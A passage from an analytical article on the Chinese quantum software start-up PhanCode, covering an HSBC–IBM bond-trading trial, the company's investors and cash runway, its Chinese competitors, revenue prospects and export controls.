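Some materials may be easier to simulate than FeMoco. In simplified models of magnets and superconductors, the same short-range interaction repeats across a regular grid, which shortens the circuit. Li names high-temperature superconductors as a suitable problem. In medicine, an accurate energy calculation could show how tightly a drug binds to its target, but not whether the drug is safe or reaches the right part of the body.

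### Industrial trials

*Enhanced fill probability estimates in institutional algorithmic bond trading* (Ciceri, Cottrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint study by HSBC and IBM. When a client asks several dealers for a price, each dealer wants to know how likely the client is to accept its offer. The data covered about 1.07 million requests for European corporate bonds between September 2023 and October 2024. The team sampled 16,000 requests from the last 69 trading days, each described by 216 numbers.

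A 109-qubit circuit on an IBM Heron processor turned each set of 216 numbers into 327 new ones. The team then trained four common types of classical model, including a neural network, on either the original or the transformed numbers. They scored how well each model separated accepted offers from rejected ones, using AUROC as in the medical tests (0.5 is chance). The scores below are medians across the models, first for trades less than a day after the training data and then for trades a day later:

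| Input to the models | Less than a day | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Simulated circuit without noise | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Quantum processor, shorter circuit | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Quantum processor, longer circuit | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The 34% gain in the paper's abstract refers to the improvement from 0.63 to 0.97. A gain that large would be extraordinary in such an unpredictable market, and Ciceri and colleagues write that its size "seems questionable". A noiseless version of the circuit performed slightly worse than no circuit, so the benefit came from the processor's noise. Replacing the two-qubit operations with idle time gave similar results, which suggests that the intended quantum calculation wasn't responsible. Simulated noise didn't reproduce the effect.

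One possible explanation is that the processor's noise drifts over time. If the trades ran in date order, the drift could have indicated when each trade happened, and the models could have learned that trades close together often end the same way. The team found a very small drift and couldn't rule out this kind of leak. They tried to exclude it by reusing the quantum numbers for similar trades that the processor hadn't seen, and the score was still 0.89. But similar trades may also be close in time, so this test doesn't rule out the leak. A better test would run the trades in random order and also give the classical models each trade's time. The study used past data and didn't measure profit, so it is not yet evidence that a quantum computer improves trading.

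In chemistry, Jin points to an IBM project that combined two 156-qubit Heron processors with Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a protein of more than 12,000 atoms. He thinks quantum computing is starting to outperform classical computing at this scale. The number of atoms is a poor measure of quantum advantage, because classical programs routinely simulate much larger systems with simpler physics. To show an advantage, the researchers would need to report which part of the calculation the qubits did, how accurate the energy was, and how long Fugaku alone would have taken to reach the same accuracy. Jin's company sells quantum hardware, so he has an interest in interpreting the result optimistically.

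Public services are running trials too. *Emergency hub placement with a neutral-atom quantum computer* (2026) uses atom arrays to choose sites for emergency hubs. The problem suits the hardware, but planners already have classical solvers for it, and a trial has to beat them to show an advantage.

### What PhanCode would need to publish

PhanCode's trials could count as evidence even if its customers stayed anonymous. For a portfolio trial, it would have to publish the cost function, the number of assets, the constraints and either the data or an artificial dataset with similar properties. It should also state whether the test problem was the same size as the customer's real one, because a bank that holds 500 bonds learns little from a test on 12.

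The choice of classical solver for comparison matters most. Ebadi's team beat one version of simulated annealing on some graphs, which Andrist and colleagues distinguish from beating the best general-purpose solver. PhanCode should compare its quantum method with at least a leading commercial solver, given the same budget and tuned as carefully. If the quantum method includes classical repairs, the company should also apply them to random guesses to show how much the quantum processor contributed.

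The published time should count every run, even those the company discarded. If a run finds the best answer 1% of the time, it takes about 458 runs to have a 99% chance of finding it at least once. At the 0.03% that Liu's group reported for raw outputs, it takes more than 15,000. The total should also include the time spent translating the problem, compiling it, waiting for the processor and repairing the answer, and the company should report the price as well. Results at several problem sizes would show whether the quantum method falls behind or catches up as the problem grows.

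In biomedicine, PhanCode could publish predictions for a set of binding energies before a laboratory measures them. It would also need to publish predictions from the best classical method, made with the same information. If the quantum predictions were consistently closer to the measurements at a similar cost, a customer would have a good reason to pay for them.

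## Investors, competitors and sources of revenue

For now, PhanCode's investors are paying for the staff and processor time it will need for trials like these. They are betting that a small software company can survive until quantum computers become useful, and that customers will then pay for its software even though IBM and Nvidia give theirs away.

### Lighthouse's two roles

In a seed round, investors usually receive new shares in return for cash. Suppose they put 50 million yuan into a company valued at 200 million beforehand. The company is then worth 250 million on paper, and the investors own 20%. If a later round gives new investors a fifth of the enlarged company, the earlier investors' share falls to 16%. PhanCode hasn't published terms of this kind.

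Lighthouse incubated PhanCode Transition, and its L2F fund led the seed round. Incubators help founders recruit, plan and find partners, and normally get cheap shares in return, so Lighthouse probably already held shares in the company when its fund led the round that priced them.

For example, if L2F paid 30 million yuan for 15% of PhanCode, the deal would value the company at 200 million. If Lighthouse held another 10% for its work as incubator, that stake would be worth 20 million on paper. If L2F accepted only 10% for the same money, the company would be valued at 300 million and the incubator's stake at 30 million. The higher price would benefit Lighthouse as incubator at the expense of L2F's investors.

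These numbers are invented, and there is no sign that Lighthouse set an unfair price. But a price set by a lead investor without an earlier stake would have been better evidence of what PhanCode is worth. Yunqi and Xiaomiao Langcheng also chose to invest, which provides some of that evidence.

The double role has advantages. Lighthouse had watched the team work before L2F invested, so it probably knew more than an outsider could learn in a few meetings. It also stands to lose twice if PhanCode fails. If L2F stayed out of the next round, other investors would take that as a warning from the firm that knows PhanCode best.

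Lighthouse also incubated MatriQ (原子矩阵), a Hangzhou company that builds neutral-atom quantum computers. PhanCode's Liu has spent years on algorithms for such machines, so a partnership would make sense, but no public announcement describes one. A partnership might give PhanCode the low-level access that its compilers need, but it might also make MatriQ's competitors less willing to share their control data with PhanCode.

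### Investors with several bets

PhanCode's other two investors have also backed a close competitor. Youshu (酉术量子), the Shanghai company behind the agent platform UnitaryLab, announced an early-stage angel round on 18 November 2026. TMTPost listed Yunqi among the new investors and Xiaomiao Langcheng among the existing shareholders. Xiaomiao Langcheng has also invested in Fuxi Quantum (伏曦量子), another quantum software company.

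Investing in several quantum software companies is a sensible strategy for an investor who believes in the field but can't tell which company will succeed. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27%. But their chances are linked, because all three need better quantum processors. If the hardware arrives ten years late, they could all run out of money.

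The overlap in investors makes Yunqi's investment weaker evidence of confidence in PhanCode's team. PhanCode may also want to be careful about what it tells shareholders who own part of a competitor. But shared investors could make a merger easier if the market proves too small for so many companies.

### How long the money might last

PhanCode hasn't disclosed how many people it employs or what it spends. The best comparison is Tuxiong (途雄量子), a Beijing quantum software company founded in July 2026. Its founder, Huang Peiyuan, left her post as an assistant professor at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management to start it. She told Hu Meng (胡萌) of Beijing News (新京报) that Tuxiong has about 20 employees, 15 of them technical, and spends most of its money on people and computing.

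The largest single expense is computers for AI. Tuxiong plans to start with one or two servers, each with eight AI processors. It needs so few because it trains existing models further instead of building its own from scratch.

A rough estimate for PhanCode can use the same pattern. Suppose each employee costs 600,000 yuan a year, including social insurance, and the company buys two servers at 2.5 million yuan each. With no revenue, and ignoring rent and quantum processor time, the seed money would last this long:

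| Amount raised | With 20 staff | With 40 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million yuan | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| 50 million yuan | 3 years 9 months | 1 year 10 months |
| 90 million yuan | 7 years 1 month | 3 years 6 months |

The number of staff affects PhanCode's costs far more than the servers do. The two servers cost about as much as eleven weeks of salaries for 40 employees. PhanCode will probably start small and grow, so its actual figures should fall between the two columns.

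Jin estimates that useful logical qubits are five years away. Over that time, forty people would cost 120 million yuan, or 125 million with the servers, which is more than the seed round could have raised. Twenty people and the servers would cost 65 million. Unless PhanCode stays small and raised a sum near the top of the range, it will need revenue or new investors well before fault-tolerant machines arrive.

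Tuxiong's location lowers its costs a little, because it pays a heavily discounted rent in a quantum technology park in Beijing's Haidian district. The park opened in October 2024 and now has more than 20 quantum companies. Huang said that some other places offer two years rent-free, but that recruiting there is hard because most of her staff have doctorates and families, and care about commuting and schools.

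RhymeQ (2026), a start-up that wants to make quantum programming as easy as writing in Python, raised $2.2 million in October 2026 in a round led by Ground State Ventures. That is about 16 million yuan, less than the smallest amount consistent with PhanCode's announcement. Hardware companies raise much more. Taiyi's 300 million yuan is three to fifteen times PhanCode's round, and Jin's company has completed three rounds in 2026 worth several hundred million yuan, according to an October interview in National Business Daily (每日经济新闻).

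Investment also exceeds sales worldwide. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that investment in quantum start-ups rose from $1.3 billion in 2023 to nearly $2 billion in 2024. National Business Daily reported that investment kept rising in 2026 but gave no total for China or the world.

### The Chinese competitors

PhanCode's plan is not unusual. At least three other Chinese companies that raised money in the second half of 2026 want to combine quantum software with AI:

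| Company | Founding and funding | Products | Quantum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhanCode | Seed round of tens of millions of yuan, July 2026 | Planned system software, algorithms and agents | No tests published |
| Zhongke Liangshu (中科量枢) | Founded March 2026; two rounds, each of tens of millions of yuan | Operating system, compiler and algorithms in development | Working with makers of neutral-atom and superconducting machines |
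| Youshu | Angel round, November 2026; amount not announced | UnitaryLab platform and UnitarySpark desktop computer | One engineering test that involved a Chinese quantum computer |
| Tuxiong | Founded July 2026; seed round from Shunwei Capital, with another under way | Compilers and applications, combined with AI | No tests published |

Zhongke Liangshu is the closest match to PhanCode. It came out of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its chief scientist, Sun Xiaoming, chairs the quantum computing committee of the China Computer Federation. Six days after PhanCode's news, Han Zhongnan (韩忠楠) reported in Securities Times (证券时报) that Zhongke Liangshu was building an operating system for different kinds of quantum processor. It also wants to integrate quantum computing deeply with AI, so its pitch to investors is almost the same as PhanCode's.

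Zhongke Liangshu, by contrast, has named its partners. It works on simulators and compilers with China Telecom, Huawei and Guodun, a Chinese quantum technology company. It also has an agreement with the exploration and development research institute of the state oil company PetroChina. They plan to study oil-field data, reservoir simulation, delivery routes and large molecules.

These are good contacts for a four-month-old company, but Han's article mentions no results or payments. Simulating molecules is also a more promising topic than analysing exploration surveys, because it needs much less input. Surveys produce enormous amounts of ordinary data, which is slow to load into a quantum processor.

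Youshu seems to be furthest along with products. By November it had upgraded its software platform, released a desktop computer that combines different types of processor, and connected its algorithms to another company's AI agents for research. The desktop computer could earn money before quantum processors are useful, if scientists find it good value for ordinary calculations. TMTPost didn't report what the test with a Chinese quantum computer achieved, or how much of the work the quantum computer did.

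Tuxiong's seed round shows how quickly investors are funding the field. Huang settled it in about a week, because she had researched venture capital at Peking University and already knew Shunwei's head of investment. That speed is a sign of trust in the founder but weak evidence about the technology, since nobody can properly examine a quantum compiler in a week, and a company founded that month was unlikely to have one yet.

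ArcLight Quantum (弧光量子), an older company, instead publishes the compiler for isQ, a quantum programming language, as open-source code. This makes it easier to attract users but harder to charge them for the compiler itself.

### Competing with free software

IBM's Qiskit and Nvidia's CUDA-Q are both free. CUDA-Q lets one program use ordinary processors, graphics processors and several makes of quantum processor. IBM can afford to give Qiskit away because it sells time on its quantum computers, and Nvidia can afford to give away CUDA-Q because it sells the graphics processors that run the classical parts of these programs.

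PhanCode has no machine to sell. It can save years of work by building on free tools, as RhymeQ did when it based its product on CUDA-Q, but customers will pay only for what those tools lack. That could be support for Chinese processors, a compiler that gets noticeably better results from a given machine, or a complete solution to a business problem. Nvidia or IBM could later add the most popular of these features to their own software.

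Free tools also leave gaps that a small Chinese company could fill. An American toolkit may support new Chinese machines late or not at all, and its developers have little reason to study the needs of a Shanghai bank. These gaps are narrow, and PhanCode's Chinese competitors are trying to fill them too.

### Who might pay

The research company Gartner forecasts worldwide quantum computing revenue of $869.9 million in 2026 and $1.1 billion in 2027, according to National Business Daily. At the exchange rate used for the seed round, 40 employees would cost PhanCode about $3.4 million a year. Covering that would take about 0.4% of the revenue forecast for 2026, and much of the money in this market goes to hardware.

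Chinese customers are already buying the electronics that control and read out qubits. Jin's company sells them, and its revenue rose from just over 3 million yuan in 2024 to 31 million in 2025, Huxiu reported. Its customers are building quantum computers, so they need the electronics whether or not the finished machines solve anything useful.

PhanCode could sell compilers and error-correction software to the same buyers. To cover 24 million yuan in salaries, it might need ten of them to pay 2.4 million yuan each. For a hardware company the size of Jin's, 2.4 million yuan would be about 8% of annual revenue, which is a high price for software that its engineers could partly write with an AI coding tool.

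Jin leads the cloud project at the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, which lets people run programs remotely on four quantum computers of about a hundred qubits each. The machines have completed more than nine million tasks for over 5,000 registered users since 2023.

Jin contrasts this with more than a trillion uses of IBM's cloud service in 2025, but the two figures almost certainly count different things. A trillion a year is about 32,000 a second, which is plausible if IBM counts every shot but not if it counts whole jobs. If each Beijing task had 1,000 shots, the Chinese total would be nine billion shots, and IBM's lead would be about 110-fold instead of 110,000-fold.

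Usage on this scale wouldn't support PhanCode for long. At a 10% commission on cloud sales, the company would need customers to spend 240 million yuan (about $34 million) a year through its platform to cover 40 salaries. That is about 4% of Gartner's figure for the whole world. If the platform had 5,000 users, each would have to spend 48,000 yuan a year, and many users of a research cloud are probably students and academics.

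According to McKinsey figures in the National Business Daily interview, more than 300 companies worldwide have worked with quantum computing firms on business problems. These firms can earn revenue from trials long before quantum advantage exists, because customers are buying knowledge about a technology that might matter later. The unnamed customers in finance and biomedicine that Lighthouse mentions could be paying for trials or taking part for free.

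Trials take a lot of labour. PhanCode would need to sell 24 a year, at one million yuan each, to cover 40 salaries. If every employee worked on them, each trial would get 20 person-months, and nobody would be left to write the compilers. Consulting could therefore keep the company in business but prevent it from building the product that investors funded.

Hardware makers also seek these customers directly. In October 2026, MatriQ signed an agreement with the life-science research institute of BGI, the Chinese genomics group, to develop and test quantum computing for health research, Yicai (第一财经) reported. Jin told National Business Daily that his company was approaching banks, biomedical firms and supercomputing centres. A hospital or bank that already deals with a hardware maker may see no need for a separate software supplier.

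Public laboratories, state-owned companies and government research programmes can buy quantum software before it makes a profit for anyone. Huang cited the concentration of state-owned companies in Beijing as one reason for starting Tuxiong there. Such customers could keep PhanCode going for years. Lighthouse says the team has worked on national research projects, and that experience should help PhanCode win their business. But a company that relies on state customers may learn to satisfy grant committees and never find out what private customers want.

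### Policy and export controls

China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) gives quantum technology a prominent place. Securities Times quotes its aim of making quantum technology and other fields "new points of economic growth". National Business Daily adds that the plan calls for exploring several technical routes, typical uses and workable business models.

The government's call for several technical routes is good for a company that wants to support all of them, because one specialised compiler might have been enough if superconducting machines had become the national standard. The call to explore business models is less reassuring, because it implies that the planners don't know yet who will pay for quantum computing either.

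American policy affects PhanCode mainly through the hardware it can use. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced export controls on quantum computers, some of their parts, and related software and technology. The controls cover machines with 34 to 99 working qubits if their CNOT error is at most 0.01%, and machines with 100 to 199 if it is at most 0.1%. Helios, with 98 qubits and an error of about 0.08%, would be just outside those limits, but two more qubits of the same quality would bring it inside.

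The controls make it harder for a Chinese company to buy the best American machines, or parts for building its own. Superconducting processors are especially vulnerable to the controls because they need refrigerators that cool them to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. China imports most of these refrigerators, at several million yuan each, and Huxiu names Bluefors and Leiden Cryogenics as the two main suppliers. Neutral-atom machines don't need such refrigerators, but they do need advanced lasers.

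This strengthens the case for software that runs on several kinds of machine, because customers could move their programs to another technology if one became hard to get. But it also limits what "cross-platform" is likely to mean for PhanCode. The company may have to develop for Chinese processors while the most accurate gates and the best logical qubits are on foreign ones.

Controls could also reduce the number of future investors. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers or make critical parts for them. The rule doesn't obviously cover a company that only writes software for other people's machines, but an American fund would need legal advice to be sure, and might prefer to invest elsewhere.

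### Why Baidu and Alibaba left

Two of China's richest technology companies have already given up quantum research. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in November 2023 and gave the equipment to Zhejiang University. Within weeks, Baidu handed its laboratory to the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, which now runs the four cloud machines.

Neither company explained its decision in detail. The most likely reasons are that both were cutting costs, quantum computing had no large market in sight, and competition in generative AI had become urgent and very expensive. A company that has to choose will usually prefer AI chips it can use this year to a quantum processor that might be useful in ten years.

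Baidu's withdrawal from quantum computing is a warning to PhanCode's investors, since Baidu had more money, its own quantum hardware and some of the same people. But it doesn't prove the investors wrong. A project that might one day earn 100 million yuan a year would make PhanCode a success, even if it is too small to matter to Baidu. Others can also now hire the experienced researchers who worked on quantum computing at Baidu and use the toolkit it abandoned.

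The hardware has also improved a great deal since then. When the two companies left, Google had shown only a slight gain in reliability from making a surface code larger. Both Google and a Chinese team have since shown much bigger gains. Customer demand hasn't changed much. Jin said in October 2026 that most sales were still to people building quantum computers, and that industrial uses were at the demonstration stage.

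### Is it too early for a software company?

Investors make a reasonable case for quantum software. Jiang Chun (蒋纯), a partner at Puhua Capital, which co-led Zhongke Liangshu's first round, told Securities Times that chips, control systems, algorithms and software must advance together, and that software will be very important in the next stage. Huang thinks Chinese software has fallen behind Chinese hardware. Both have money at stake, but Jin, who sells hardware, agrees that quantum algorithms are underdeveloped.

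He also says that the people who build quantum computers don't know which industrial problems to work on, while the people with those problems don't know what the machines can do. A software company whose team understands both algorithms and hardware is well placed to translate between them.

Software is also cheaper to develop than hardware. An investor in a superconducting company loses most of the money if neutral atoms become the dominant technology, while a software company can move the upper layers of its compilers and most of its staff to the new technology. This flexibility is valuable because research spending is shifting. Superconducting machines receive the largest share, according to McKinsey data in Huxiu, but spending on neutral atoms is growing fastest and has overtaken spending on trapped ions.

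The timing is harder to defend. Jin expects the market to take off once somebody shows a verifiable advantage on a real problem, and he doesn't think any number of qubits or level of fidelity will be enough on its own. A company founded in 2026 will have a mature product and two years of experience if that happens in 2028. But if it doesn't happen until 2034, the company will have spent eight years maintaining compilers for machines that no longer exist, and a newcomer with better AI tools could catch up in months.

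Hardware makers could also absorb the software business. Jin wants his company to become the Nvidia of quantum computing, with machines and a software platform that everyone else builds on. His reason for making his own chips also applies to software. He argues that chip design and manufacturing went together in the early semiconductor industry and separated only when it matured, and that quantum computing is still at the early stage. The American company IonQ also brought chip manufacturing in-house when it completed its purchase of the chip manufacturer SkyWater in July 2026.

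Compilers depend on the details of a machine at least as closely as chip designs do, so by the same logic the machine's maker will probably write the most valuable layer of software. That would leave independent companies with the upper layers, where free tools are strongest.

PhanCode's investors could still do well if a hardware maker bought the company. For example, if they invested when it was worth 250 million yuan and it sold three years later for 750 million, they would triple their money, provided no later round had reduced their share. Customers would lose the independent supplier they had been promised, because the new owner would have little reason to keep improving software for its competitors' machines.
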